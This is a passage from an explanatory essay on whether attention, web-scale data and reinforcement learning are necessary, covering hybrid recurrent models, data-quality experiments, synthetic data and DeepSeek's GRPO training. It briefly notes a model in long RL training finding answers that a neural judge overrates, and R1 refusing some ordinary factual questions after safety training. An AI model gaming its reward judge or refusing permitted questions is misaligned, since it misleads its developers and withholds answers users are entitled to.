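Multiplying S by the table I leaves S unchanged, and α_t and β_t are numbers between 0 and 1 that the layer calculates from the current token. Suppose S is a single row, (5, 7), which records that x is 5 and y is 7 in a computer program. The key for x is (1, 0). When the program sets x to 9, a β of one half erases the old value stored under that key, and the last term writes the new one, so S becomes (9, 7). An α slightly below 1 makes all the stored values shrink slowly. A β close to 1 reverses the sign of the old value instead of erasing it, which lets the layer track something that switches back and forth.

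This layer still passes a state from token to token, but it can train in parallel. Each update multiplies S by one table, M, and adds another, W, and neither depends on S. Two updates in a row therefore combine into one:

S_2 = (S_0 M_1 + W_1)M_2 + W_2 = S_0(M_1 M_2) + (W_1 M_2 + W_2)

One chip can combine the updates for tokens 1 to 64 while another combines those for 65 to 128, before either has the starting state S_0. An LSTM's updates don't combine like this because its gates depend on its previous output.

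### What a fixed memory can't do

Each recurrent layer in Olmo Hybrid has a state of 1.05 MiB at any text length, whereas the more memory-efficient form of attention needs 128 MiB per layer at 32,000 tokens. Items stored in such a small state interfere with each other. Each key has 96 numbers, so one table can hold at most 96 keys that are fully separate from each other. With more keys, looking up one item also returns parts of others. A thousand names and telephone numbers would be hard to store this way, and a long random string is even harder to copy because it can't be summarised.

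Cooper, Diakonikolas and colleagues (2026), in *Expressivity-Efficiency Tradeoffs for Hybrid Sequence Models*, proved a general version of this. For a broad family of recall tasks, the total state size of a purely recurrent model across all layers must grow in proportion to the amount of text it might have to recall, because a memory of b bits can distinguish only 2^b different preceding texts. Sliding-window attention has a corresponding limit, because its window lengths must add up to the distance the model has to look back.

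On its own, the proof doesn't restrict real models much. A 1.05 MiB state has about 8.8 million bits, and a random token from a vocabulary of 50,000 takes about 16, so a perfect code could fit more than half a million tokens into one layer. Real layers fall far short of that. *Physics of Language Models* (2026), a series of controlled experiments on small models, found recurrent layers less reliable than a Transformer of the same size at retrieving a stated fact, even when the surrounding text was only about 4,000 tokens long. The accuracy scores don't show whether the layers failed to store the fact or failed to read it back.

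Attention has its own weakness, which is tracking a long series of changes. If someone hides a ball under one of three cups and swaps the cups a thousand times, finding the ball means following the swaps in order. A recurrent layer can do this one swap at a time. A Transformer has a fixed number of layers, and if a widely believed conjecture about computation is right, no Transformer can solve general problems of this kind at every length. A hybrid can follow the ball with its recurrent layers and then use attention to look up what the text said about that cup. Merrill and colleagues proved, under a similar assumption, that a hybrid can solve some problems combining tracking and lookup that neither kind of layer can solve alone.

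### Olmo Hybrid

Hybrids may not write better English, since few documents involve a thousand swaps. Merrill and colleagues, most of them at the Allen Institute for AI, tested this by training two models on up to 6 trillion tokens with nearly the same recipe. Olmo 3 has 6.8 billion parameters and uses attention in every layer, with a sliding window of 4,096 tokens in three quarters of them. Olmo Hybrid has 7.0 billion parameters and replaces the sliding-window layers with Gated DeltaNet, so it has three recurrent layers for each attention layer.

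Olmo Hybrid reached Olmo 3's score on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of academic and professional knowledge, with 49% fewer tokens. It reached Olmo 3's loss on web text with 35% fewer. These are compute-equivalent gains of about 2.0 and 1.5. The later training stages included a period on long documents, and "final" in the table means after that period.

| Test | Olmo 3, pretrained | Olmo Hybrid, pretrained | Olmo 3, final | Olmo Hybrid, final |
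|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | 23.3 | 27.0 | 54.6 | 55.1 |
| Code | 19.6 | 17.1 | 30.9 | 32.4 |
| Multiple choice, science and technology | 64.0 | 67.4 | 66.2 | 70.0 |
| Multiple choice, other subjects | 71.9 | 75.5 | 78.2 | 80.4 |
| General question answering | 68.5 | 66.8 | 72.5 | 72.9 |
| MMLU Pro (harder version of MMLU) | 31.2 | 35.7 | 37.2 | 41.7 |
| BBH (difficult reasoning tasks) | 48.6 | 52.2 | 64.0 | 65.2 |
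| LBPP (Python problems) | 6.3 | 2.9 | 17.7 | 16.8 |
| DM Math (generated maths questions) | 15.7 | 13.2 | 23.6 | 23.4 |

After pretraining, Olmo Hybrid was behind Olmo 3 on code, general question answering, LBPP and DM Math. By the end, it had overtaken Olmo 3 on the first two and was slightly behind on the others. The pretraining columns are the fairer comparison, because the team gave Olmo Hybrid a different data mixture and a larger batch size in the next stage. The team trained each design only once at full size, so the smallest differences could be due to chance, but the hybrid also did better in their fully controlled experiments at smaller sizes.

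On RULER, a test of finding and using information in long texts, Olmo 3 won at 4,000 tokens, by 95.8 to 92.8, but lost at 64,000, by 70.9 to 76.9, when both models used the same method for extending their context. At 4,000 tokens, Olmo 3's sliding window of 4,096 tokens covers the whole text, so the model was in effect using full attention in every layer, which may well be why it won there. On longer texts the window covers only part of the text, so the experiment compared recurrence with sliding windows more than with full attention.

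In *Comparing Transformers and Hybrid Models at the Token Level*, Li and Merrill (2026) looked at which tokens the hybrid predicted better than the Transformer. The hybrid's loss was 0.038 lower on content words such as nouns and verbs, which means it gave the right word about 4% more probability, and 0.024 lower on function words such as "of" and "the". It had almost no advantage on phrases that had already appeared in the text. In artificial tests, the hybrid was better at remembering which person had which role, and the Transformer was better at choosing the right closing bracket. This fits the theory fairly well, since a Transformer can look up a repeated phrase or an open bracket in the earlier text.

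Much of the attention in a finished model can be replaced too. In *Priming*, Chattopadhyay, Nunez and colleagues at Amazon (2026) replaced half the attention layers in trained Qwen3 Transformers with recurrent ones. They trained each new layer to imitate the one it replaced, then trained the whole model further. This took less than 0.5% of the tokens used to pretrain the original. At 32 billion parameters, the hybrid scored within about 1% of the same Transformer given the same extra training, and used roughly half the memory. However, these hybrids inherited most of their knowledge from a Transformer, so they don't show that the field could have done without Transformers.

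### Why MiniMax went back to full attention

The best evidence against hybrids comes from MiniMax, which had already built one. MiniMax-Text-01, released in January 2025, mixed full attention with Lightning Attention, a recurrent layer that is simpler than Gated DeltaNet and cannot erase individual entries. Its successor, M2, used full attention in every layer. Sun, the head of M2's pretraining, explained the decision in October 2025 in *Why Did M2 End Up as a Full Attention Model?*

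The early hybrids matched full attention on standard benchmarks, including MMLU and BBH. At larger scale, they were clearly worse at multi-hop reasoning, in which a model has to find one fact to know which fact to look for next. The team designed a test for this weakness and improved the hybrid until it seemed to match full attention, but couldn't tell whether the test would still predict real performance at a larger scale, or what other weaknesses it had missed.

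Some of the reasons were about engineering. Even in training, many recurrent designs are limited by how fast a chip can move data, so much of its computing capacity goes unused. They are also more sensitive to rounding errors, which matters because developers store numbers with few digits to save memory. The software that lets a service reuse its work on the earlier part of a conversation was built for attention. Sun expected engineers to solve all of these problems.

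MiniMax had also tried sliding windows, and later published some results in its technical report, *The MiniMax-M2 Series* (MiniMax, 2026). Every sliding-window variant did worse than full attention at retrieval, multi-hop reasoning and learning from examples in the prompt. On benchmarks within 32,000 tokens, the differences were small and neither was consistently better. Sun suspected that the attention heads responsible for retrieval form early in pretraining, so that converting a model afterwards damages them, and that people can't identify them all by hand. Chattopadhyay and colleagues chose which layers to convert by measuring how much each one mattered, which may be why their conversions went better.

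A plausible reason hybrids struggle with multi-hop questions is that they have fewer attention layers for doing successive lookups. To answer "In which city was the author of this book born?", a model has to look up the author and then the city. One attention layer can do the first lookup and a later one the second. *Improving the Expressive Power of Hybrid Sequence Models via Multi-Hop Retrieval* (2026) proves that, to chain lookups, a block with a single full-attention layer needs a capacity that grows at least with the square root of the problem's size, however many recurrent layers it has. It proposes letting a layer search the stored tokens several times in succession. The bound matters less for large hybrids, since a 60-layer model with attention in a quarter of its layers still has 15 attention layers.

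*Physics of Language Models* also reports that none of its hybrids became reliable at two-step reasoning, whatever their share of attention. This is evidence against hybrids only if a full-attention model of the same size does better.

The Olmo Hybrid results don't answer MiniMax's objection, because they rely partly on the same benchmarks that had misled MiniMax and only cover models up to 7 billion parameters. Two later and far larger hybrids, Kimi K3 and Qwen3.8-2.4T, are a better answer. They are among the leading open-weight models, even though they may still have some weakness in multi-hop reasoning. MiniMax's own return to full attention was short, since M3 uses sparse attention in most layers.

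### Models with no attention at all

If recurrence works in three quarters of the layers, it might work in all of them. *xLSTM Scaling Laws* (Beck, Schweighofer and colleagues, 2025) compared xLSTM, an attention-free descendant of the LSTM, with a Transformer of the Llama 2 type. The version of xLSTM used stores its memory as a table, like Gated DeltaNet, and trains in parallel. The 672 training runs covered models from 80 million to 7 billion parameters, and most used texts of 8,192 tokens.

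xLSTM reached a lower loss than the Transformer at every level of compute. The researchers think this is because recurrence needs less compute than attention, which leaves more for the rest of the network. The best xLSTM for a given compute budget is therefore larger than the best Transformer, and models of the same size reach about the same loss with either design. The advantage should grow with text length, because the compute attention needs grows faster.

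The largest runs used 8.5 × 10^22 FLOP, more than six times the 2023 budget at which Gundlach and colleagues predicted a 352-fold disadvantage for the LSTM. Their prediction therefore applies to the classic LSTM, not to recurrence in general, and the 352-fold figure doesn't measure the value of attention.

One reason for caution is that several of the researchers work at NXAI, the company that develops xLSTM. Another is that Llama 2 dates from 2023, and a newer Transformer with sparse attention would have been a stronger baseline. Most importantly, average loss hides the weakness that theory predicts. In ordinary web text, only a small share of tokens depends on the exact wording of something thousands of tokens earlier. A model could predict all the other tokens slightly better, and so have a lower average loss, but still be useless for finding one clause in a contract.

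None of the eleven leading open-weight models that Tan and colleagues examined is purely recurrent. Even companies that want to save memory keep some attention layers. IBM built its Granite 4.0 models mostly from recurrent layers and reports memory savings of up to 70%. But IBM's *Hybrid thinking* describes occasional attention layers that handle fine-grained comparisons between tokens.

### Diffusion language models

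Diffusion language models generate text in a different order. An ordinary language model writes one token at a time from left to right. A diffusion model starts with a block of blank or random tokens and improves many of them at once over several rounds, much as an image generator turns noise into a picture.

Inception, an American start-up, released a reasoning model of this kind, Mercury 2, in February 2026. According to The Decoder's *Inception launches Mercury 2, the first diffusion-based language reasoning model*, the company measured 1,009 tokens a second and a response time of 1.7 seconds, compared with 14.4 seconds for Google's Gemini 3 Flash. Mercury 2 scored 74 on GPQA Diamond, a set of difficult science questions, and Gemini 3 Flash scored 90. Google showed its own experiment, Gemini Diffusion, in May 2025, and it roughly matched one of Google's smallest models of the time.

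Diffusion is a way of generating text, and it still needs a network to make the predictions. That network is usually a Transformer, although The Decoder mentions diffusion systems together with alternatives to the Transformer. LLaDA, an open diffusion model from 2025, uses a Transformer whose attention runs in both directions, since the tokens to the right are also available. Diffusion is therefore evidence that a language model doesn't have to write from left to right, but it provides little evidence about whether the model needs attention.

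### Which part was necessary?

The pure Transformer, with attention in every layer and no recurrence, isn't necessary in the practical sense. Nearly half of the leading open-weight models no longer use it, and in the closest comparison at 7 billion parameters, the hybrid needed less compute. MiniMax and the builders of hybrids disagree about how much full attention to keep.

Attention itself is harder to do without. Recurrent layers are measurably weak at retrieval, and every leading model uses attention. But neither fact shows how much performance a model would lose without it, and nobody has published a purely recurrent model at the scale of Kimi K3. A fair test would train one with as much compute as a strong hybrid and compare the two on loss, exact recall, multi-hop questions and long programming tasks. The recurrent model might also compensate for its weak retrieval by using a tool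 to search the original document. Until somebody tries this, it is reasonable to think that frontier systems need some attention now, but not that they always will.

Parallel training is the Transformer feature most likely to be necessary. Every serious rival to the Transformer has it, and researchers gave up part of the LSTM's original design to add it to the LSTM's successors. But nobody has isolated its effect, since xLSTM also has a larger memory and newer components than the LSTM. Parallel training also didn't have to come from the Transformer. Merrill and colleagues trace parallel recurrent networks back to work by Bradbury and colleagues in 2017, the year the Transformer appeared. Without the Transformer, researchers with growing budgets would have had a strong reason to develop that idea, and the real delay might have been well under 3.6 years.

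## Is web-scale data necessary?

A developer can change a model's training data without changing its architecture. The phrase "web-scale data" covers the amount of text, its origin on the open web and its quality, and a corpus can have one of these without the others. OpenWebText, a public imitation of the corpus used to train GPT-2, comes from the web but has only about 9 billion tokens. A publisher's archive might be small and offline but of excellent quality. AlphaGo Zero used no human data, but it could generate games from the rules of Go, and no similar rules can generate useful English.

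### How much text, compared with a person

Training sets have grown from GPT-3's 300 billion tokens to between 20 and 45 trillion for the leading open-weight models of 2026 whose developers publish a figure. Some of this increase makes the models cheaper to run and isn't needed to reach their level of performance. The Chinchilla rule recommends about 20 tokens per parameter. In the lecture *Synthetic Data Powering Pretraining*, NVIDIA researcher Tramel (2026) puts recent practice at about 614 tokens for each parameter that a model uses to process a token. A company trains a model once but may run it billions of times, so training a small model for longer than the rule recommends saves money overall.

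A larger model could reach the same loss with less text, and the scaling law from the opening section gives a rough idea of how much less. With infinitely many parameters, the term A/N^α disappears, and D can shrink until B/D^β has grown enough to fill the gap. For a model that follows the Chinchilla rule, the amount of data falls by a factor of

(1 + β/α)^(1/β)

With Hoffmann and colleagues' fitted exponents (α = 0.34, β = 0.28), this is about 8.5. Under the same law, the saving is about 200 for a model trained on 100 times as many tokens per parameter as the rule recommends.

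People need far less data. The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel (2026), in *The data black hole at the center of AI*, estimates that a person hears and reads about 2,000 words an hour, or roughly 200 million tokens by adulthood. DeepSeek V4 Pro was trained on 32 trillion tokens, 160,000 times as many. Patel's own ratio of nearly a million fits only a model trained on about 200 trillion tokens. If making a model infinitely large cut the data it needed by a factor of 200, it would still need 800 times as much as a person.

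One objection is that evolution did the pretraining. Patel replies that the genome is too small to hold the results. It has about 3 billion base pairs, less than a gigabyte of information, while a frontier model's weights take up terabytes. Evolution could still have supplied a good learning procedure and useful drives such as curiosity, which need much less space than a trained network.

Another objection is that people learn from more than words. *Dissolving the deep learning sample efficiency gap*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, argues that a child's sights, sounds and other sensations, if counted as tokens, plausibly match or exceed a frontier corpus. Patel counts only tens to hundreds of billions of tokens, and the two estimates differ so much partly because most of what people see is repetitive. In a comment on the essay, the researcher Steven Byrnes points out that people born blind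 miss most of this sensory input and are just as intelligent, which seems to me the better reply.

The essay is more convincing about skills learned late. It describes a 2018 experiment by Dubey and colleagues, who disguised the ladders, keys and monsters in a simple video game so that players couldn't recognise them. The time people needed to finish rose from under 2 minutes to over 20. A teenager who learns to drive in 20 or 30 hours likewise starts with years of experience that a network with random initial weights lacks. Byrnes accepts this, but points out that nobody has a learning algorithm that could spend 18 years on videos, books and games and then learn to drive in 30 hours.

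Web-scale data isn't strictly necessary for general intelligence, because people develop it without trillions of words. In practice, developers need far more text than a person does until somebody finds a way for models to learn as people do.

### What better text has been worth

The most direct measurement of data quality is Patel and Han's *Pretraining progress is mostly data* (2026). For each year from 2019 to 2025, they chose one published training recipe and one public corpus. The recipes range from GPT-2 to OLMo-2 and include the architecture, the optimizer (the rule for updating the weights) and the training schedule. The corpora range from OpenWebText, which contains pages that Reddit users linked to and upvoted, to UltraFineWeb, whose builders trained a classifier to predict which pages would improve a model.

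Patel and Han then trained models on combinations of recipe and corpus at five budgets between 10^17 and 10^19 FLOP. At each budget they tried several model sizes to find the best balance between parameters and tokens. Every run used the same tokenizer and a context of 2,048 tokens. The models had learned from different kinds of text, which would have made comparing their losses unfair. Patel and Han instead used OLMES, a set of ten fairly easy benchmarks made up mostly of multiple-choice questions.

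| Change from 2019 to 2025 | Compute-equivalent gain at 10^19 FLOP | Gain per year |
|---|---|---|
| Newer corpus | 12.0 | 1.51 |
| Newer recipe | 3.7 | 1.24 |
| Both | About 15, from the yearly rate | 1.57 |

Data improvements were worth 3.2 times as much as improvements to the recipe. If compute grows fivefold a year, a lost factor of 12 would delay progress by about a year and a half.

This result is almost entirely about the quality of data, not the amount. At 20 tokens per parameter, 10^19 FLOP is enough to train a model of about 290 million parameters on 5.8 billion tokens, and even tiny OpenWebText has that much text. The result also can't show whether text has to come from the web, since the corpora at both ends of the comparison did.

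Patel and Han also report that improvements to the recipe and the corpus are mostly independent in their effect on test scores. They trained all 49 combinations of recipe and corpus at 3.16 × 10^18 FLOP, and a sum of one effect for the recipe and one for the corpus explained 88% of the variance in scores. The other 12% includes noise, since each combination was run only once. Measured in compute, however, the gains overlap a good deal. Multiplying the separate gains of 12.0 and 3.7 gives 44, about three times the gain from making both changes together.

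Patel and Han acknowledge that their largest runs used about 1/32,000 of GPT-3's compute, and that the balance could be different at the frontier for two reasons. First, much research on recipes has gone into making huge runs possible, by keeping training stable and splitting the work across thousands of chips, and none of that helps a tiny model. Second, a small model has little capacity to spare for bad text, whereas a big one may be able to absorb it. Developers who filter heavily also have to repeat the remaining text, which can be worse than using more text of lower quality.

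The results also depend on the benchmark. The Pile, a corpus with many scientific papers, patents and computer code, did worse than the older OpenWebText. This is unsurprising because the test consists largely of questions in ordinary English, and a programming test might well have reversed the order. Patel and Han mainly tuned the learning rate, so they think the uncertainty about the recipes is larger than their error bars show. Choosing a different recipe or corpus for each year would also have changed the numbers.

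A year earlier, the researcher Beren Millidge had proposed much the same experiment in *Most Algorithmic Progress is Data Progress* (2025) and predicted that the data would matter more. He said he was arguing from experience. His main example is that Alibaba's Qwen3 performs far better than Meta's Llama 2 with nearly the same architecture. Qwen3 also trained on about 18 times as many tokens, 36 trillion against 2 trillion, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of data quality. Millidge thinks the more important difference is that Qwen3's data included huge numbers of mathematics problems, programs and quiz questions like those in the benchmarks.

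He thinks "quality" largely means similarity to the tasks that people test. He compares the modern model to a child coached for an exam since birth, and suspects that Llama 2 contains more information about obscure forum posts from 2008 than the modern model does. This makes the factor of 12 harder to interpret, because UltraFineWeb's classifier selected pages for their effect on model performance. Part of the gain may therefore be better preparation for tests like OLMES.

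The data explanation fits the small savings that Gundlach and colleagues measured for most architectural changes. But they attribute most of the long-run gain to a few changes that matter more at large scale, and Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* presents both explanations as possibilities. Experiments at 10^19 FLOP can't distinguish between them.

### Can models write the text?

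If quality matters this much, a developer could have an existing model write better text than the web provides. Kang, Ardalani and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Demystifying Synthetic Data in LLM Pre-training* by training more than 1,000 models of up to 3 billion parameters on as many as 200 billion tokens. Their web text was unfiltered English text from Common Crawl. A 7-billion-parameter model from the French company Mistral rephrased these pages as clear prose or as questions and answers, or wrote new textbook chapters on topics taken from them.

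| Training text | Compared with web text alone |
|---|---|
| Rephrased text only | No faster |
| One third rephrased, two thirds web | Same loss with 5 to 10 times less training, at larger data budgets |
| Textbooks only | Clearly worse |
| Two thirds textbooks, one third web | Worse |
| One third textbooks, two thirds web | Better after about 20 billion tokens |

It is odd that a mixture beats both of its components. Kang and colleagues found that every corpus lacked some words that are common in the test texts, so combining sources fills some gaps. But this can't fully explain the result, because Common Crawl had the widest vocabulary and the closest match to the tests, and it still did worse than the mixtures. The best share of rephrased text settled at around 30%. Rephrasing with a 70-billion-parameter model worked no better than with an 8-billion-parameter one, presumably because rewording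 a page takes little knowledge.

The factor of 5 to 10 probably overstates the benefit of synthetic text, since filtering alone could have improved the unfiltered baseline. *BeyondWeb* (2025), from DatologyAI, a company that sells data curation, has a similar weakness. An 8-billion-parameter model trained on its rephrased data reached a given accuracy with 7.7 times fewer tokens than with RedPajama, a lightly curated web corpus, but only 2.7 times fewer than with Nemotron-Synth, a strong synthetic dataset from NVIDIA. These factors also leave out the cost of rewriting. Tramel estimates that rewriting with an 8-billion-parameter model adds a third to the cost of training, which reduces the saving over RedPajama from 7.7 to about 5.8.

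Models can deteriorate when they learn from other models' output. If each generation trains only on the previous one's text, rare facts and phrasings disappear. Kang and colleagues saw signs of this with the textbooks but none with rephrased text. They tested only one generation, so repeated rounds could still cause deterioration.

All of these experiments still depend on web text. Mistral's model learned to write from it, and the pages the model rephrased came from Common Crawl. Microsoft's Phi models went further towards replacing web text. Phi-1.5, an early one, relied largely on synthetic textbook-style text, but Tramel notes that later versions mixed web text back in. About 40% of the data for Phi-4 was synthetic.

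*Dissolving the deep learning sample efficiency gap* describes two other experiments that better separate the text from its source. In 2025 Yang and colleagues found pairs of related documents within a corpus and trained a model to write the second from the first. They then used that model to produce new documents from the same corpus. It had no stronger model to learn from, although they used an outside model to find the pairs. Models of 3 and 6 billion parameters gained up to 60% of the improvement that 20 times more unique text would have brought. So a model doesn't learn everything in a corpus by reading it once, and a developer can extract some of the rest by using more compute.

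In 2026 Lee and colleagues first trained a language model to predict patterns from cellular automata, grids of cells that change step by step according to a hidden rule. After 160 million tokens of this, the model learned from ordinary text 1.4 to 1.6 times as fast. This initial training even worked better than starting with ten times as many tokens of web text. Apparently some of what a model gets from the web is the general habit of inferring a rule from context, and simple programs can teach that. But they can't teach facts about the world, and all the models in the experiment still went on to train on human text, mathematics or code.

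### Licensed text and repeated text

Another way to avoid relying on the open web is to train only on text whose owners allow its use. In 2025 Kandpal and colleagues released the Common Pile, 8 terabytes of public-domain and openly licensed text from 30 sources such as research papers, old books, government documents and code. They used it to train two 7-billion-parameter models called Comma, one on 1 trillion tokens and the other on 2 trillion. The models performed about as well as Meta's Llama 1 and Llama 2 of the same size, which were trained with similar amounts of compute on text chosen with much less care about licensing. Comma was relatively good at academic knowledge and code, and weaker on some tests of everyday common sense.

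A small model could therefore reach a 2023 standard without training on unlicensed text. The Common Pile is weaker evidence on whether web data is necessary, because the researchers downloaded most of it from websites and included openly licensed pages from Common Crawl. It also provides little evidence about frontier models, because their developers train on ten or twenty times as many tokens and would run short of good licensed text.

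They could read the same text several times. In 2023 Muennighoff and colleagues trained models of up to 9 billion parameters on repeated data and fitted a formula for what the repeats are worth:

D′ = U + U R* (1 − e^(−R/R*))

U is the number of unique tokens, R the number of repeats after the first pass, and D′ the amount of fresh text that would have had the same effect. R*, which sets how fast the value of repetition fades, came out at about 15. Four passes are equivalent to 3.7 passes' worth of fresh text, while 40 passes are equivalent to only about 15. Even with unlimited repetition, 1 trillion unique tokens would be equivalent to at most about 16 trillion fresh ones, half of what DeepSeek V4 Pro used. Tramel reports that repetition harms mixture-of-experts models sooner, starting after about two passes, because each expert is trained on only a fraction of the tokens and can memorise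 them more easily.

Stronger regularisation, meaning measures that discourage memorising, raises this ceiling. Kim, Kotha and colleagues studied in 2025 how to train with a fixed amount of text and unlimited compute. They found that the best weight decay, a setting that shrinks every weight slightly at each step, was about 30 times the usual value. They matched their baseline with about a fifth of the data by combining this with repetition, larger models and averaging over several separately trained networks. Their main experiments used 200 million tokens, which is also Patel's estimate of what a person takes in by adulthood. The resulting models fell far short of an adult's command of language, so a fivefold saving is small next to the gap. Nobody has shown that the saving holds at trillions of tokens.

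Rephrasing text is another way to repeat it, and probably a better one. According to Tramel, Moonshot AI found that its Kimi K2 model learned at least as much from training once on each of ten different rewordings as from training ten times on one rewording.

### Tasks that a model sets itself

Absolute Zero, a 2025 method from Zhao and colleagues, uses no outside problems after pretraining. One model both sets and solves programming puzzles. It writes a short program with an input, a computer runs the program, and the model must then predict the output, find an input that would give a stated output, or reconstruct the program from examples. The model gets the most reward for setting puzzles that it solves only occasionally, and none for setting puzzles that it never solves. Training a 7-billion-parameter Qwen coding model this way raised its average score on programming and mathematics tests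 by about ten points.

R-Zero, from Huang and colleagues in the same year, uses two copies of a model, a challenger that writes questions and a solver that answers them. The challenger is rewarded most for questions the solver gets right about half the time. There is no interpreter to check the answers, so the solver is trained to give its own most common answer, which is treated as correct. As the questions got harder over three rounds, the accuracy of these answers fell from 79% to 63%, though the solver still improved.

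Both methods start from models pretrained on trillions of tokens, although their names suggest learning from nothing. A network with random weights would almost never write a program that runs, so it would have nothing to learn from. The two methods reduce the need for human-written exercises but not for pretraining. Absolute Zero also depends on the interpreter to check answers, and few subjects outside programming and mathematics have an equivalent.

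### When does the public text run out?

In the best-known estimate, published in 2024, Villalobos and colleagues at Epoch AI put the usable stock of public human-written text at about 300 trillion tokens, with a range of 100 trillion to 1,000 trillion. They expected the largest training sets to match this stock between 2026 and 2032. A corpus of 45 trillion tokens would reach 300 trillion in 2.7 years if it doubled every year, or in 1.7 years if it tripled every year. These dates are uncertain because a developer's published count may include synthetic and repeated tokens, and because models could use less text per parameter if text became scarce.

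Progress can continue even when data runs short. Forethought's *Data bottlenecks won’t prevent an intelligence explosion* (2026) accepts that limited data already reduces the gains from larger pretraining runs. But it argues that once AI systems could do AI research themselves, progress would come mainly from better methods, which by definition get the same ability from less compute and less data.

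Patel and Han's result casts some doubt on this, since much of what researchers have measured as better methods may be better data. Forethought takes this possibility seriously. So far developers have improved data largely by filtering it, rewriting it and paying experts for demonstrations, all of which draw on skill that people already have. People can't demonstrate skill beyond that of the best humans, so past that level AI systems would have to construct better examples themselves, by thinking for longer or by setting problems whose answers they can check. They would also have to learn about their own inventions without anything like the millions of human-written tutorials, discussions and programs that now explain the Transformer.

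Forethought expects these handicaps to slow every step by about the same proportion, and would be surprised if they more than doubled the total time. Suppose three successive advances would have taken 12, 6 and 3 months. If each takes 50% longer, they take 18, 9 and 4.5 months, and progress still accelerates. The argument assumes the handicap stays constant. If it doubled with each advance, so that they took 1.5, 3 and 6 times as long, each would take 18 months and progress would not accelerate. Forethought gives reasons to expect a constant handicap but no measurements, which can't yet be made for data above human level.

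The main objection is that for most work the data doesn't exist. *The Goodhart Singularity* (Reed, 2026), published four months before Forethought's essay, argues that learning efficiently from data doesn't help when there is no data. The web contains a lot of code but mostly commentary on everything else, and training on that commentary is like teaching AlphaZero from chess journalism. There is no public archive of how people closed a funding round or negotiated a ceasefire. Reed thinks simulations won't fill the gap, because the people who build them don't know what customers prefer until they see how real customers behave.

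Forethought agrees that such jobs need real-world data but disagrees about how long it would take to collect. If 1,000 people in an occupation wore cameras and recorded their screens for four months, they would produce more than 300 years of experience, enough for a system that learned as efficiently as a person. It is uncertain whether employers would share these recordings, and Forethought assumes competition would push them to. Reed's objection is strongest where results take years to appear, because recording more people at once doesn't make the outcome of a drug trial or a corporate strategy arrive sooner.

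Reed also asks how far coding models would have come if the internet had never existed, and guesses that making up for its absence would have taken tens of billions of hours of human labour. Ten billion hours is 5 million people working full-time for a year. This is only a guess, but it suggests that, at least for programming, human labour could in principle have replaced the web, though it would have been too expensive for anyone to fund.

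## Is reinforcement learning necessary?

GPT-3 wrote fluently and picked up new tasks without any RL. Leading models later learned to work on a mathematics or programming problem for thousands of tokens and usually get it right, and it is harder to tell whether this ability requires RL. Developers teach it mainly through RL with verifiable rewards (RLVR), where an automatic check provides the score.

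### How a model learns from checked answers

DeepSeek trained R1 with a method called group relative policy optimisation (GRPO). One update has four steps:

1. The current model writes a group of answers to the same problem, for example eight.
2. A program compares each final answer with the known one and gives a reward of 1 or 0.
3. Each reward becomes an advantage, which measures how far the answer was above or below the group's average.
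4. Gradient descent makes the tokens of answers with a positive advantage more probable and the tokens of the others less probable.

The advantage of answer i is

A_i = (r_i − mean(r)) / std(r)

where r_i is its reward, and the mean and standard deviation are those of the group. Suppose two of the eight answers are correct. The mean is 0.25 and the standard deviation is √(0.25 × 0.75), or about 0.433. Each correct answer has an advantage of 0.75/0.433 = 1.73, and each wrong one has −0.25/0.433 = −0.58. The two positive numbers and the six negative ones cancel out, so the update shifts probability from the wrong answers to the right ones.

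| Correct answers out of 8 | Advantage of each correct answer | Advantage of each wrong answer |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | – | 0 |
| 1 | 2.65 | −0.38 |
| 2 | 1.73 | −0.58 |
| 4 | 1.00 | −1.00 |
| 7 | 0.38 | −2.65 |
| 8 | 0 | – |

Two safeguards keep the model from changing too fast. The first caps the benefit of changing an answer's probability by more than a set proportion in one update. The second penalizes the model for drifting away from a reference copy of itself.

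The method assigns credit crudely, giving every token of a correct answer the same advantage, even tokens in mistaken steps. The model also learns nothing from a group in which every answer is wrong. Cai, Fang and colleagues (2026), in *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, treat this as the main obstacle to learning hard problems. If the model solves a problem 1% of the time, a group of eight answers has a 7.7% chance of containing a correct one. At a success rate of 0.1%, the chance is 0.8%. RLVR therefore needs a starting model that already succeeds sometimes.

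### DeepSeek-R1-Zero

The clearest demonstration of RL without worked examples is R1-Zero, which DeepSeek built alongside R1. *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) describes how the company applied GRPO directly to the base model of V3, with no supervised fine-tuning first. The model earned rewards for correct final answers in mathematics, for code that passed test cases, and for putting its reasoning in a marked section before the answer. DeepSeek avoided using a neural network to judge answers, because a model in long training tends to find answers that such a judge overrates.

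The main test was the 2024 American Invitational Mathematics Examination (AIME), a contest for strong secondary-school students that had 30 problems across two exams. R1-Zero's average score rose from 15.6% to 71.0%, or from about 5 problems to 21. Taking the most common of 64 answers to each problem raised the score to 86.7%. The later version of the paper, published in *Nature* in 2025, reports a rise from 15.6% to 77.9%.

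R1-Zero's answers also grew from hundreds of tokens to thousands during training, although nobody had told it to write more. Words such as "wait", "mistake" and "check" became five to seven times as frequent. "Wait" was almost absent early on and became common only after about 8,000 training steps.

RL alone can make a base model good at solving contest problems, but R1-Zero's outputs were unpleasant to read and sometimes mixed languages. For R1, DeepSeek first fine-tuned the base model on thousands of readable examples, then applied RL. It used the resulting model to generate new examples, fine-tuned the base model again on those, and finished with more RL. Supervised examples weren't necessary for the reasoning, but they made the model a better product.

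### What post-training adds to a shared base

DeepSeek's V3, R1-Zero and R1 all started from the same base model, so pretraining can't explain the differences between them. V3 is the ordinary chatbot, which answers without long reasoning.

| Test | V3 | R1-Zero, first edition | R1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 | 39.2 | 71.0 | 79.8 |
| MATH-500 (contest problems) | 90.2 | 95.9 | 97.3 |
| GPQA Diamond | 59.1 | 73.3 | 71.5 |
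| LiveCodeBench (programming problems) | 36.2 | 50.0 | 65.9 |
| Codeforces rating (programming contests) | 1134 | 1444 | 2029 |
| SWE-bench Verified (repairs to real software) | 42.0 | Not given | 49.2 |
| MMLU | 88.5 | Not given | 90.8 |
| SimpleQA (short factual questions) | 24.9 | Not given | 30.1 |

The gains are largest on contest problems and much smaller on general knowledge. R1 scored lower than V3 on a Chinese test of factual questions, 63.7 against 68.0, mainly because safety training had made it refuse some of them. R1 also improved only modestly at software repair, which DeepSeek attributes to having very little RL data for such work.

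DeepSeek had applied some RL to V3 and had trained it on examples from an early R1-type model, so V3 isn't a clean example of a model without RL. R1-Zero's score of 15.6% at the start of its training is a better baseline, though it understates the base model's ability, since a base model often fails to present its answer in the expected form.

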